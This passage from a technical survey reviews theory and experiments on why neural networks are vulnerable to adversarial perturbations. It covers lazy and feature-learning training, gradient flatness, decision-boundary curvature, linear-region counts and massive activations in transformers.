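A more important case is Dohmatob and Bietti's theorem about the random initial function f₀. They state that including f₀ in the linearised network leaves the test error unchanged but adds q to the gradient measure. With d = 450 and Γ = I/d, q is about 1 for B = I/√d and 451 for B = I/d. But for a quadratic activation, the linearised network can learn f₀, so weights that minimise the error cancel it completely. If training leaves f₀ in place, the test error must rise too. They report simulations that match both formulas, which is hard to reconcile with this argument.

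Dohmatob and Bietti's result for training the output layer doesn't have this problem. Training with a penalty λ on the change in the output weights leaves a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the initial weights along each eigenvector of the matrix of average products of neuron outputs, where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Nothing of f₀ remains if there is no penalty, but otherwise f₀ worsens both the test error and the gradient. They treat the penalty as a stand-in for early stopping.

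### Robust and fragile lazy networks

Wang and colleagues proved that every lazily trained network in their setting is vulnerable, whereas the early-stopped networks of Hou and colleagues are as robust as any method allows. The two results measure success differently, but that does not explain the contrast. Where |f*| is at least 1, an attacker can give the output the wrong sign only by causing an error of at least 1, so the share of inputs where this happens is at most the adversarial risk.

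The two results also differ in their assumptions about width. Wang and colleagues' vulnerability theorem has an upper limit on the width, so it doesn't cover the networks of Hou and colleagues, who fix d and let the width grow without limit. But Montanari and Wu removed a similar limit for random networks, so width probably doesn't explain the different conclusions.

The dimension matters more. To cancel the initial gradient, which has length about √(d/2), training must learn a gradient of the same length. This requires C₀, which limits how far the weights move, to be at least of order √d. If d is fixed, √d is a constant, and enough data can remove the initial function. But training cannot remove it in Wang and colleagues' setting, where C₀ stays fixed as d grows.

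Hou and colleagues avoid the problem by using paired initial weights. For a target of smoothness (d + 1)/2, which matches the NTK, the norm of the early-stopped function and the total movement of the weights both stay bounded as n grows. In that respect the network is as lazy as those Wang and colleagues study.

With unpaired weights, the trained network would contain the additional term

f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−tK(X,X)/n)) f₀(X),

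the part of the initial function that training has not yet removed. Stopping early keeps the network from fitting noise, but it also leaves more of this term in place. Paired weights therefore matter most for networks that stop training early.

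## Networks that learn features: guarantees that do not assume a lazy regime

The proofs for lazy networks treat the trained gradient as the gradient at random initialization plus a limited correction. They no longer apply once the hidden weights have moved far from their initial values, as they often do in ordinary training. Researchers call such training rich, or feature learning. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, stress that it takes several forms, depending on the architecture, the learning rule and the data. No theorem about adversarial examples covers all of these forms. Each result below relies on some fact about the trained weights other than closeness to initialization, and each assumes a simple kind of data. As before, inputs have length about √d, and networks have one hidden layer unless stated otherwise.

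### The limit of very long training

Let f(x) = Σ a_ℓ max(0, w_ℓ·x + b_ℓ), and suppose that gradient flow trains all the weights with the logistic or the exponential loss. Once every training input has the right label and the loss is low enough, the weights grow without limit. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that their direction nevertheless converges. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions, called KKT conditions, for finding the smallest weights with y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 at every training input x_i with label y_i = ±1. For the hidden weights these conditions are

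w_ℓ = a_ℓ Σ λ_i y_i s_iℓ x_i, summed over the training inputs,

where λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i = 0 unless y_i f(x_i) is exactly 1. The factor s_iℓ is 1 if neuron ℓ is active at x_i, 0 if it is inactive, and something in between if the neuron is exactly at its threshold. Every hidden weight vector is therefore a combination of training inputs, and nothing of the random start remains.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses this equation instead of assuming that the weights stay close to their initial values. It considers n training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular, in the sense that n(M + 1) ≤ (d + 1)/3, where M is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. If each class contains at least a fraction c of the inputs, there is a single vector z, a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, that changes the network's classification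 of every training input when subtracted from the positive inputs and added to the negative ones. The length of z is at most of order √(d/n)/c, regardless of the network's width or initialization.

More robust networks exist for the same data. For instance, if no inner product exceeds d/2, a network with one neuron per training input withstands every perturbation shorter than √d/8.

Because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, subtracting z lowers the sum entering every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the sum entering every neuron with a negative one. No neuron's contribution to the output can therefore increase, whichever neurons switch on or off along the way, so the proof does not need the gradient to be nearly constant. Some neurons with negative output weights may be inactive at first, so the proof bounds how far below their thresholds they can be and uses the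 first part of the step to bring them up to threshold. The rest of the step takes the output from 1 to −1.

An example from the paper shows how far such a network can be from linear. Take d perpendicular training inputs, half of them in each class, and let

f(x) = Σ y_i max(0, x_i·x/d).

At each training input, one neuron is active and all the others are exactly at their thresholds. Adding a small multiple of every negative input to a positive input switches on half the neurons at once. For d = 784, a step of about 1.4 brings the output to zero, although the input has length 28. Lowering the biases very slightly turns the other neurons off at x_i. The gradient there then has length 1/28 and the first-order margin is about 28, but the boundary is still only about 1.4 away. Subtracting 1 from each neuron's sum and doubling its weights gives a network with the same training outputs that withstands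 any perturbation shorter than 7. But its weights are larger, and the maximum-margin problem favours small weights.

The theorem covers only a handful of random inputs when d = 784, because their inner products are about 28. In experiments with random labels, Vardi and colleagues went up to n = d^1.5 and still found that one vector much shorter than √d changed the network's classification of every input on the margin. At least 92% of the training inputs were on the margin, to within 10%. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 made hardly any difference. To get close to the limit that training converges to, they had to continue until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than is usual in practice.

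### Clusters and new inputs

A network that fails at its training inputs might still do better elsewhere, and real data sets contain many similar inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses both points. Its data come from K Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d. The noise has standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. The number of training inputs must be at least K ln²d and below a limit that grows faster than any power of d, so it can be much larger than d.

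With high probability, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies new inputs accurately, but is vulnerable at almost all of them to a perturbation along the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres. The perturbation's length is at most of order √(d/K)/c, where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. By contrast, a network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8. Since the direction depends only on the data, the same perturbation transfers between all networks that long training could produce.

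These constants also require very high dimensions. For perpendicular centres and σ = 1, the theorem's condition allows two clusters only if d exceeds about 1.4 million, but if σ is only 1/√d, it allows them at d = 784. The condition makes the two classes linearly separable, though Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to many more clusters. They assume, rather than prove, that gradient flow reaches a low training loss.

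### One direction against every cluster

A small example shows why one direction can harm every input. Let d = 784, and take 16 clusters with perpendicular centres μ₁, …, μ₁₆ of length 28, the first eight of them positive. A network can separate the classes with two neurons, each using the sum of one class's centres:

F(x) = max(0, u₊·x) − max(0, u₋·x),

where u₊ = (μ₁ + … + μ₈)/784 and u₋ = (μ₉ + … + μ₁₆)/784. F is 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one.

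Now let z be 1/16 of the sum of the positive centres minus 1/16 of the sum of the negative centres. Its length is 7. Subtracting z from μ₁ gives

(15/16)μ₁ − (1/16)(μ₂ + … + μ₈) + (1/16)(μ₉ + … + μ₁₆).

The positive neuron receives 15/16 − 7/16 = 1/2, and the negative neuron receives 8/16 = 1/2. F is therefore zero, and any longer step changes the class. The same z works for all eight positive clusters, and −z works for the negative ones. A nearest-centre classifier would still assign the input to μ₁, and its boundary is 19.8 away. The attack on F works by changing the input's overlap with 16 centres at once, while the input gets its score from only one.

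For K clusters the distance is √(d/K), or 1/√K of the input's length. The network is much less robust than the best classifier, but the perturbation is tiny only if K is enormous. Averaging over ten kinds of digit gives a distance of 32% of the input's length. A network would have to average over about 137,000 perpendicular clusters to match the 0.27% perturbations that DeepFool found on ImageNet.

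A single gradient step can also fail against F. When noise moves a positive input slightly, the negative neuron is inactive about half the time, and the gradient is then u₊. A step against this gradient lowers the positive neuron to zero but leaves the negative neuron inactive, so F falls to zero but not below it. The universal direction z works because it changes both neurons.

### When training averages the clusters

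Two-neuron averaging was first a conjecture about what ReLU networks learn. Min and Vidal (2024) proposed in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that gradient flow from very small weights turns every positive neuron towards the average of the positive centres and every negative neuron towards the average of the negative centres. In a test with 1,000 dimensions, ten clusters and 2,000 neurons, the trained ReLU network came close to the predicted function, F.

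Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for perpendicular clusters with σ = 1. They follow gradient descent step by step from a small random start instead of relying on the KKT conditions, so their result holds after a finite time. They train only the hidden weights and biases. Each weight vector comes close to a weighted average of cluster centres, with nearly equal coefficients within a class, and perturbations of order √(d/K) then fool the network.

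Min and Vidal explain the averaging by what happens early in training, when the weights are still tiny and the neurons mostly turn, growing only later. Suppose two positive clusters have perpendicular centres, and a positive neuron makes an angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees with the first centre. Both clusters activate the neuron, and ReLU gives their pulls equal strength, so φ changes at a rate proportional to cos φ − sin φ. This rate is positive below 45 degrees and negative above, so the neuron turns towards the average of the two centres.

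### Learning the clusters separately

Min and Vidal replace ReLU with an activation they call pReLU, which computes

max(0, w·x)^p/|w|^(p−1).

For inputs of length 1, this is the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between w and x. Clusters closer to the neuron's direction therefore pull harder. In the example with two clusters, the rate of turning becomes proportional to

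cos φ·(sin φ)^(p−1) − sin φ·(cos φ)^(p−1).

At φ = 30 degrees, this is 0.37 for p = 1, zero for p = 2 and −0.16 for p = 3. With p = 3, the neuron turns towards the nearer centre, and different neurons end up representing different clusters.

Their 2024 paper proved only part of this, for training data that consist of the exact centres. Min and Vidal (2025) gave the full proof in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. For Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres, they show that if perturbations can be as large as √2/2 (about 71%) of the centres' length, no classifier can stay correct on more than the larger class's share of inputs. In high dimension, the two clusters in any pair lie close to two parallel hyperplanes, one each, that are √2 times the centres' length apart, and any boundary between them is within half that distance of one of the hyperplanes.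 They also prove that gradient flow on a pReLU network with p > 2 finds a classifier that is robust almost up to this limit, without training on any attacked inputs.

The theorem assumes the squared loss, equally many training inputs from each cluster, very small variance within clusters, and a small initialization in which each neuron's input and output weights have equal norm. The guarantee also requires the network to match an ideal classifier closely. For p = 3, ensuring half the optimal radius requires an error of at most about 0.0007 on the unit sphere, where the ideal output at a cluster centre is 1. Min and Vidal state this step for functions whose output scales in proportion to the input, whereas the output of a pReLU network scales with the pth power. Their mistake does not affect the guarantee, because only the sign of the output matters.

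The robust classifier is no closer to linear than the fragile one of Vardi and colleagues. If lengths are scaled so that a cluster centre has length 1, the ideal pReLU classifier has value 1 and a gradient of length p at that centre. For p = 3 the first-order margin is therefore 0.33, less than half the true distance of 0.71 to the decision boundary, because the gradient changes in a way that helps the defender.

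In an experiment with 2,000 dimensions and 20 clusters, ReLU networks with two and four layers, a tanh network and logistic regression all failed at perturbations far below the optimum, while a pReLU network with p = 3 withstood perturbations close to it. Results on real images are harder to interpret. When trained to tell even digits from odd ones, pReLU networks became more robust as p grew, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that the robustness comes from hidden features remaining more varied. Very large values of p stall training because almost every neuron's output vanishes.

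Li and colleagues keep ReLU and change the labels. When the network is trained to predict each example's cluster rather than only its class, the hidden neurons provably learn individual cluster centres. The resulting binary classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible order. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels also made networks more robust under ordinary training. However, this method requires knowing the clusters. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, look for such clusters in the internal representations of pretrained networks, where they are more plausible than among raw pixels. Turning a distance between representations into a guarantee about images also requires knowing how much the pretrained network can amplify a perturbation.

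Guarantees for other architectures have other restrictions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) considers transformers that read labelled examples of a task and produce a linear classifier for it. Because the classifier is linear, its loss under the worst attack has a simple formula. With enough data, gradient flow on this loss reaches the best possible robust classifier. However, the guarantee is for training only the last layer, and for training against attacks from the beginning.

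### Directions that training never changes

Most of these results on averaging and its remedies assume very small initial weights. With standard initialization, some of the initial randomness can survive even in a network that has learned features. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies training data that lie in an r-dimensional subspace. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to a hidden weight vector, so the vector changes only within the subspace. The component perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value, and this part of the network stays lazy however far the rest of the vector moves.

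With random weights of variance 1/d and fixed output weights of ±1/√k, the part of the input gradient perpendicular to the subspace has a typical length of

√(share of active neurons × (d − r)/d).

Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the length is at least this value divided by √2. For MNIST, 153 directions hold 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in these directions and half the neurons were active, the formula would give 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the whole gradient before training. Real images also have some variance in the other directions, so training changes those weights somewhat.

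They also construct a perturbation that changes the class. It points along or against the untrained part of Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ, which is the universal direction of a random network with the data subspace removed. Its length is of order |f(x)| if the attacker can use a constant share of the neurons and a constant share of the directions. The proof counts only the active neurons that oppose the current class, because it cannot control which others switch on. It therefore requires d − r ≥ 32(k − 1)·log(k²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons for the MNIST figures.

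A proof for wider networks might reuse the methods for random ones. If the data lie exactly in the subspace, training never uses the weights perpendicular to it, so they remain independent of what the network has learned. Moving x off the subspace is then like moving the input of a random network, except that training has set each neuron's distance from its threshold. The gradient should be nearly constant if few neurons are close to their thresholds at x, but training can put many neurons close to their thresholds, as in the example of Vardi and colleagues.

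The network's vulnerability also depends on the size of its output. In the MNIST example, an output of 5 (a logistic loss of 0.007) gives a first-order margin of about 8, or 28% of the input's length. For images of ImageNet size, with nearly all directions off the subspace, the margin would be about 2% of the input's length. Longer training increases the output while the untrained weights stay the same, which is why those weights do not appear in the KKT limit. But the output grows only logarithmically with training time, so doubling the output requires roughly squaring the training time.

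Melamed and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to start with smaller weights, which shrinks the leftover gradient in the same proportion. The second is to add a penalty (λ/2)·Σ|w_ℓ|² to the loss, which multiplies the untrained components of the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step of size η. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and d = 784, these components take about 74,000 steps to shrink to 1/√(2d) of their initial size.

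Their theorems bound only the gradient at x, which is not enough to prove robustness. A short argument does prove it for perturbations v perpendicular to the data. Since ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, f changes by at most |v| times the largest singular value of the matrix of untrained weights. This value is about β(√k + √(d − r)) for initial weights of standard deviation β. Dividing f(x) by it gives a certified distance in these directions, which grows as β shrinks.

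Pairing the initial neurons removes the random gradient from a lazy network, but it helps less when the network learns features. The untrained components of a pair cancel only where both neurons are active, and feature learning can leave one active and the other inactive. If this happens to half the pairs at an input, the leftover gradient in the MNIST example still has length 0.45.

None of these remedies protects against perturbations within the subspace. In experiments with three-layer networks, on points from a sphere and on MNIST projected to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights increased the distance to the decision boundary perpendicular to the subspace but hardly changed the distance within it. This agrees with the theorem of Li and colleagues, in which networks average the clusters even though they start from small weights. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens when the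 data lie on a curved surface. The perpendicular directions then vary from point to point, so training may change weights in all of them.

The table gives distances as fractions of the input's length, without constants.

| Work | Data | Training | In place of closeness to the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | n nearly perpendicular inputs | Gradient flow, infinite time | KKT equation for the weights | Vulnerable at training inputs, 1/√n |
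| Frei and colleagues | K nearly perpendicular clusters | Gradient flow, infinite time | KKT equation for the weights | Vulnerable at new inputs, 1/√K |
| Li and colleagues | K perpendicular clusters | Gradient descent from small weights, finite time | Step-by-step analysis of the weights | Vulnerable at 1/√K; robust to a constant fraction with cluster labels |
| Min and Vidal (2025) | K perpendicular clusters, small variance | Gradient flow from small weights, pReLU with p > 2 | Neurons turn towards single clusters | Robust up to nearly √2/2 |
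| Melamed and colleagues | Any data in a subspace | Gradient descent from standard weights, hidden layer only | Weights off the subspace never change | Vulnerable at \|f(x)\|/√d |

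## How constant are the gradients of trained networks?

The guarantees for feature learning cover simple data and mostly networks with one hidden layer. None applies to a deep network trained on photographs, so experiments have to establish how constant such a network's gradient is. Few experiments measure how much the gradient changes over the distance an attack covers, and much of the evidence is indirect.

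### What to measure

Let f be the difference between the scores of the predicted class and one competitor. The linear calculation at an input x depends on the relative gradient change,

α = max |∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)| / |∇f(x)|, over all δ no longer than R,

where R is slightly more than the distance to the boundary. This is θ/g in the flatness bounds, so the true distance lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 − α) times the first-order margin. With α = 0.5, the distance can be anything from two-thirds of the margin to twice the margin, and from α = 1 there is no upper bound.

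Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, but comparing two attacks gives a lower bound. Suppose the shortest class-changing step directly against the gradient is ρ times as long as the shortest class-changing perturbation found by any method. Under the flatness bounds, ρ is at most (1 + α)/(1 − α), so α must be at least (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1). If ρ is 2, the gradient changes by at least a third of its length somewhere within the longer step's length of the input.

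Many experiments sample δ at random instead, which can miss most of the change. Suppose the Hessian has one large eigenvalue λ and is otherwise zero. A step of length R along the eigenvector changes the gradient by λR, but a random step of the same length changes it by only about λR/√d, which is 55 times less for CIFAR-10 images and 388 times less for ImageNet. Random steps are informative in a wide random network with a smooth activation, where the eigenvalues are of similar size, but a trained network may have a few dominant eigenvalues.

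*SORA* (2026) describes such an average-case measure, ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. ELLE takes two random points within the attacker's limits and a third on the line between them, and compares the training loss at the third point with the linearly interpolated value. For a quadratic loss, the error is proportional to the curvature along the line, so curvatures of opposite sign can cancel.

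Measuring the loss instead of the logits causes a different problem. With two classes, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−f)), and its gradient is, up to sign, the gradient of f times the probability of the wrong class. If the network is 99.9% confident, this probability is 0.001 at the input and 0.5 at the boundary. The gradient of the loss therefore grows 500-fold between the two, even if f is exactly linear.

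The loss is also convex in the input whenever the logits are linear. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the loss becomes locally convex within a few epochs of fast adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks. This is consistent with nearly linear logits, but convex logit differences or curvature in the loss function itself could also make the loss locally convex.

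A test of the linear prediction should cover the whole distance to the boundary. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a suitable range, from the image to twice the smallest step at which the fast gradient sign method causes a misclassification. It measures the mean squared error of a linear prediction for the true class's logit. But the boundary depends on the difference between two logits, so the errors in both matter.

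### Decision boundaries around CIFAR-10 images

Paiton and colleagues studied ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The table shows the share of images that each ResNet-50 network misclassifies within a given distance along the first and tenth directions. For comparison, a uniformly mid-grey image has a length of about 28, since pixel values run from 0 to 1.

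| Perturbation length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

These results are evidence against exact linearity. If the logits of a ten-class network were linear, only nine vectors would matter, the gradients of the differences between the predicted class's logit and each of the others. The search would find no more than nine directions, apart from small effects of the pixel limits and imperfect optimisation. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one to the next.

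A perpendicular crossing also gives a lower bound on how much the gradient changes. Suppose a step v of length s is perpendicular to ∇f(x) and brings f to zero. The slope along v starts at zero and must reach −f(x)/s somewhere along the step, so the gradient changes by at least f(x)/s. Relative to the gradient's length at x, the change is at least the first-order margin divided by s. If the crossing occurs at 2.5 times the first-order margin, the gradient changes by at least 40%.

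To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 images with ten directions each and replaced ReLU with ELU, an activation with a continuous slope. At each boundary point, they expressed one input coordinate as a function of the other 3,071 and derived a matrix called the shape operator. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, which describe how the boundary bends along 3,071 perpendicular directions.

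They argue that an older formula, which Poole and colleagues used in 2016, gives wrong answers because it fails their test on spheres. That formula projects the Hessian onto the directions tangent to the boundary and divides by the gradient's length, as in the expression for boundary curvature given earlier. But for a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, the average error they report is exactly 1/(rn). We would expect this error if the formula gives the correct curvature, 1/r, in all n − 1 tangent directions and an extra zero along the gradient, and the two methods agree once that zero is discarded.

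### What the sign of the curvature means

Paiton and colleagues call curvature positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as a sphere does around a point inside it. Positive curvature helps an attacker who can't move straight towards the nearest boundary point. Let r be the distance from the image to that point and κ the size of the curvature, assumed equal in all directions. If κr = 0.1, an attacker moving at right angles to the shortest path reaches the boundary after a distance of 4.4r, but would never reach a flat boundary.

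If the curvature is negative, the boundary bends away from the input and many directions miss it altogether. A straight line at an angle φ to the shortest path reaches a sphere of curvature κ only if sin φ ≤ 1/(1 + κr). For κr = 0.1, the limit is 65 degrees, and an attacker restricted to a random subspace of the CIFAR-10 input space would need about 530 dimensions to succeed on a typical image. For κr = 0.01, about 60 would be enough. Attacks do succeed in small random subspaces, which suggests that the boundary does not bend away strongly on average.

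Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point. The curvature was more extreme in the subspaces spanned by the adversarial directions than in random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, more clearly in the adversarial subspaces than in the random ones. The training method affected the boundary more than architecture or test accuracy did.

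In ordinary networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, even within the adversarial subspaces, which suggests that the boundary bends away from the image. This is surprising, because a boundary that is close in many perpendicular directions should bend towards the image in those directions. One explanation is that several flat boundaries with different classes surround the image. The sign could also be wrong, because the published formula gives +1 at the top of a unit circle around the image and −1 at the bottom, unless one first rotates the axes to match the gradient. The result therefore depends on how the code oriented the axes.

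It is also unclear how adversarial training affects the accuracy of the linear calculation. The median distance to the boundary rose from just over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. If the distance r grows sevenfold while the curvature κ shrinks sevenfold, their product κr stays the same and the boundary is just as curved on the scale of an attack. Paiton and colleagues plot distance and curvature separately and do not report the product.

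No positive curvature at the nearest boundary point can exceed 1/r, where r is the distance to that point, because otherwise another boundary point would be closer. Moving the boundary away therefore lowers the limit on positive curvature, but negative curvature has no such limit.

### Gradient change over the length of an attack

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measured the relative gradient change in two adversarially trained classifiers, a Swin-L vision transformer for ImageNet and a WideResNet for CIFAR-100. They moved away from each test image in 100 equal steps, until the largest pixel change reached 4/255 for ImageNet or 8/255 for CIFAR-100, and compared the gradient at each point with the gradient at the image.

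The gradient barely changed along random directions. Along its own direction, it also changed little between neighbouring points, but these small changes added up to a larger total, which varied widely between images. The random steps changed every pixel by the maximum amount, whereas the gradient steps changed only the pixel with the largest gradient entry by that much. The gradient therefore changed more over a shorter Euclidean distance in the direction that matters most for a single-step attack.

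The average total was nearly the same for both data sets, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many dimensions. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign of near-linearity at the mesoscopic scale. But their definition requires the relative change to tend to zero as the dimension grows, for steps much shorter than √d, and a fixed limit per pixel lets the step grow like √d. The estimate for random ReLU networks, √(R/(π√d)), depends only on R/√d, so it would not fall with resolution either. Testing the definition would require a step of fixed length in the same units.

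Melamed and colleagues also compared the logits with their linear approximations as an image was moved toward an adversarial example. The curves looked similar for several images, but less so for an image on which other attacks had failed. They suspect that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. Averages over all images could hide such a pattern.

*Semantic Router* (2025) found a comparable limit in language models that accept images. It linearised these models' image features around an adversarial perturbation and then added an ordinary image at increasing strength. The approximation was accurate for small steps, but its error became substantial as the steps grew.

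The MALT attack is an indirect test of the first-order margin. It computes this margin for each of the 100 highest-scoring classes by dividing the gap between that class's score and the predicted class's score by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. It then runs a standard 100-step attack targeting each of the nine classes with the smallest margins. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, chooses its nine targets by score alone.

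On nine adversarially trained models, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.07 percentage points more. On ImageNet, it took about a fifth as long as AutoAttack. In two examples, the successful target class had only the 18th highest score in one and the 52nd in the other. The first-order margin is therefore useful for ranking classes, but it could still be wrong by a large factor, because multiplying every class's margin by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

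### A proof for directions away from the data

The same paper contains a theorem about networks with one hidden layer whose training data lie in an r-dimensional subspace. Training leaves the weight components perpendicular to this subspace at their random initial values, so the methods for random networks apply to those components.

The theorem assumes a smooth activation whose slope is always at least some β > 0 and changes at a rate of at most L. If the network has at least about d − r hidden neurons, then with high probability, moving a distance R off the subspace changes the perpendicular part of the gradient by at most about LR/√(d − r), up to logarithms. This part has length at least about β√((d − r)/d). The printed theorem leaves out the factor √((d − r)/d), which is close to 1 when most directions lie off the subspace.

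The network is thus nearly linear in these directions, no matter how far the other weights have moved. But the result needs the lower bound on the slope, which excludes ReLU and GELU. Without that bound, training could switch off nearly every neuron at an input. The theorem also controls only the perpendicular part of the gradient, so it doesn't cover perturbations within the subspace.

### Linear regions near the data

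A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of its regions, so several researchers have counted regions near the data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) sampled up to 25 perpendicular directions around an image and placed points a small distance r away on both sides. They then counted the neurons that were active at some of these points but not at others.

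In fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small language model, this count fell early in training, rose, and then fell again. During the second fall, the kinks moved away from the training images and gathered around the decision boundary. At about the same time, long after test accuracy had levelled off, the networks started to withstand PGD attacks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost reached clean accuracy after 200,000. Humayun and colleagues did not see this delayed robustness in networks with batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use.

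The count applies to a much smaller neighbourhood than an attack covers. They used a radius of r = 0.005 for convolutional networks and 0.0001 for ResNet-18. The smallest attack they tested changes every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.7. That is more than 300 times the larger radius and about 17,000 times the smaller one.

Moving the kinks to the boundary may even make the linear prediction worse. Suppose f starts at 1, falls at a rate of 0.1 over a distance of 1, and then falls at a rate of 1. The boundary is 1.9 away, but the first-order margin is 10. The function is linear around the input, but local flatness fails at the radius needed to reach the boundary. A small gradient at the input can also mislead a gradient-based attack, so robustness to PGD with only a few steps is weak evidence that the boundary has moved away.

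Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give region density a precise definition. They add small Gaussian noise to the biases and measure the expected area of the kinks per unit of volume. If every neuron affects the output, the density at x is

Σ |∇z_i(x)| ρ_i(z_i(x)), summed over all hidden neurons,

where z_i is the sum entering neuron i before the bias and ρ_i is the probability density of its noisy threshold. A neuron contributes a lot if its input changes quickly with x and is close to the threshold.

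They prove that a low density of kinks limits the average length of the network's gradient over the data, relative to how strongly its later layers can amplify a change. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the density and the average gradient length both dropped late in training while robustness rose. The bound applies to the gradient's length, but flatness depends on how much the gradient changes. The density also doesn't measure how much the gradient jumps at each kink. Doubling the output weights doubles every jump without moving any kinks, and the size of a jump relative to the gradient depends on how the neurons combine.

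### Transformers and language models

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report the same migration of kinks in larger architectures in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They used AutoAttack and studied several models, including vision transformers, a small GPT model and the language model Pythia 160M. For the language models, the attack perturbed the vectors that represent the tokens.

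They attribute the migration to massive activations, a few entries in a hidden layer that grow far larger than the rest. Such an entry acts like a large bias, pushing every neuron with a large enough weight on it far above or below its threshold. Small changes to the input then no longer switch the neuron on or off.

To test this, they set the largest activations to zero and counted how many predictions, correct or not, stayed the same under attack. They compared the result with setting the same number of random activations to zero.

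| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Kinks near the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
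| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The large activations clearly matter for stability, but the accuracy figures show that removing them also damages the model in other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the kinks. The theorem also makes strong assumptions. For a neuron with 1,000 equal-sized weights, the massive activation must be about 32 times as large as the norm of all the other activations. This condition must hold for every neuron, including any that give the massive activation little weight.

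Counting kinks is also less informative for a transformer than for a plain ReLU network, because attention and normalisation layers change the gradient continuously even if no neuron switches, and a GELU network has no exactly linear regions. Fahradyan and colleagues provide evidence that neurons become more stable around the data, but do not measure how much the gradient changes over the length of an attack.

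### Testing the assumptions about data

Flat gradients are one explanation for why adversarial perturbations shrink relative to the input as the dimension grows. Another comes from theorems based on the distribution of the data, such as the one for compact regions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether images meet the assumptions of those theorems.

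One such theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, assumes that the density of each class has an upper limit that does not grow too quickly with the dimension n. To check this assumption, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with their principal components and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). The theorem applies to perturbations with a mean squared pixel change of γ only if πγ is larger than about λ. In their experiments, γ was typically 0.0001 or less, while the average λ for one set of images rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. For those images, πγ was therefore typically thousands of times too small for the theorem to apply.

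The exact values of λ are less certain. The method requires more images than dimensions, so the researchers generated at least 30,000 per class by altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. Images of 96 × 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and altered copies of so few originals probably vary too little in most of them. This would make the estimates of λ too high, but the true values still seem unlikely to be small enough for the theorem to apply.

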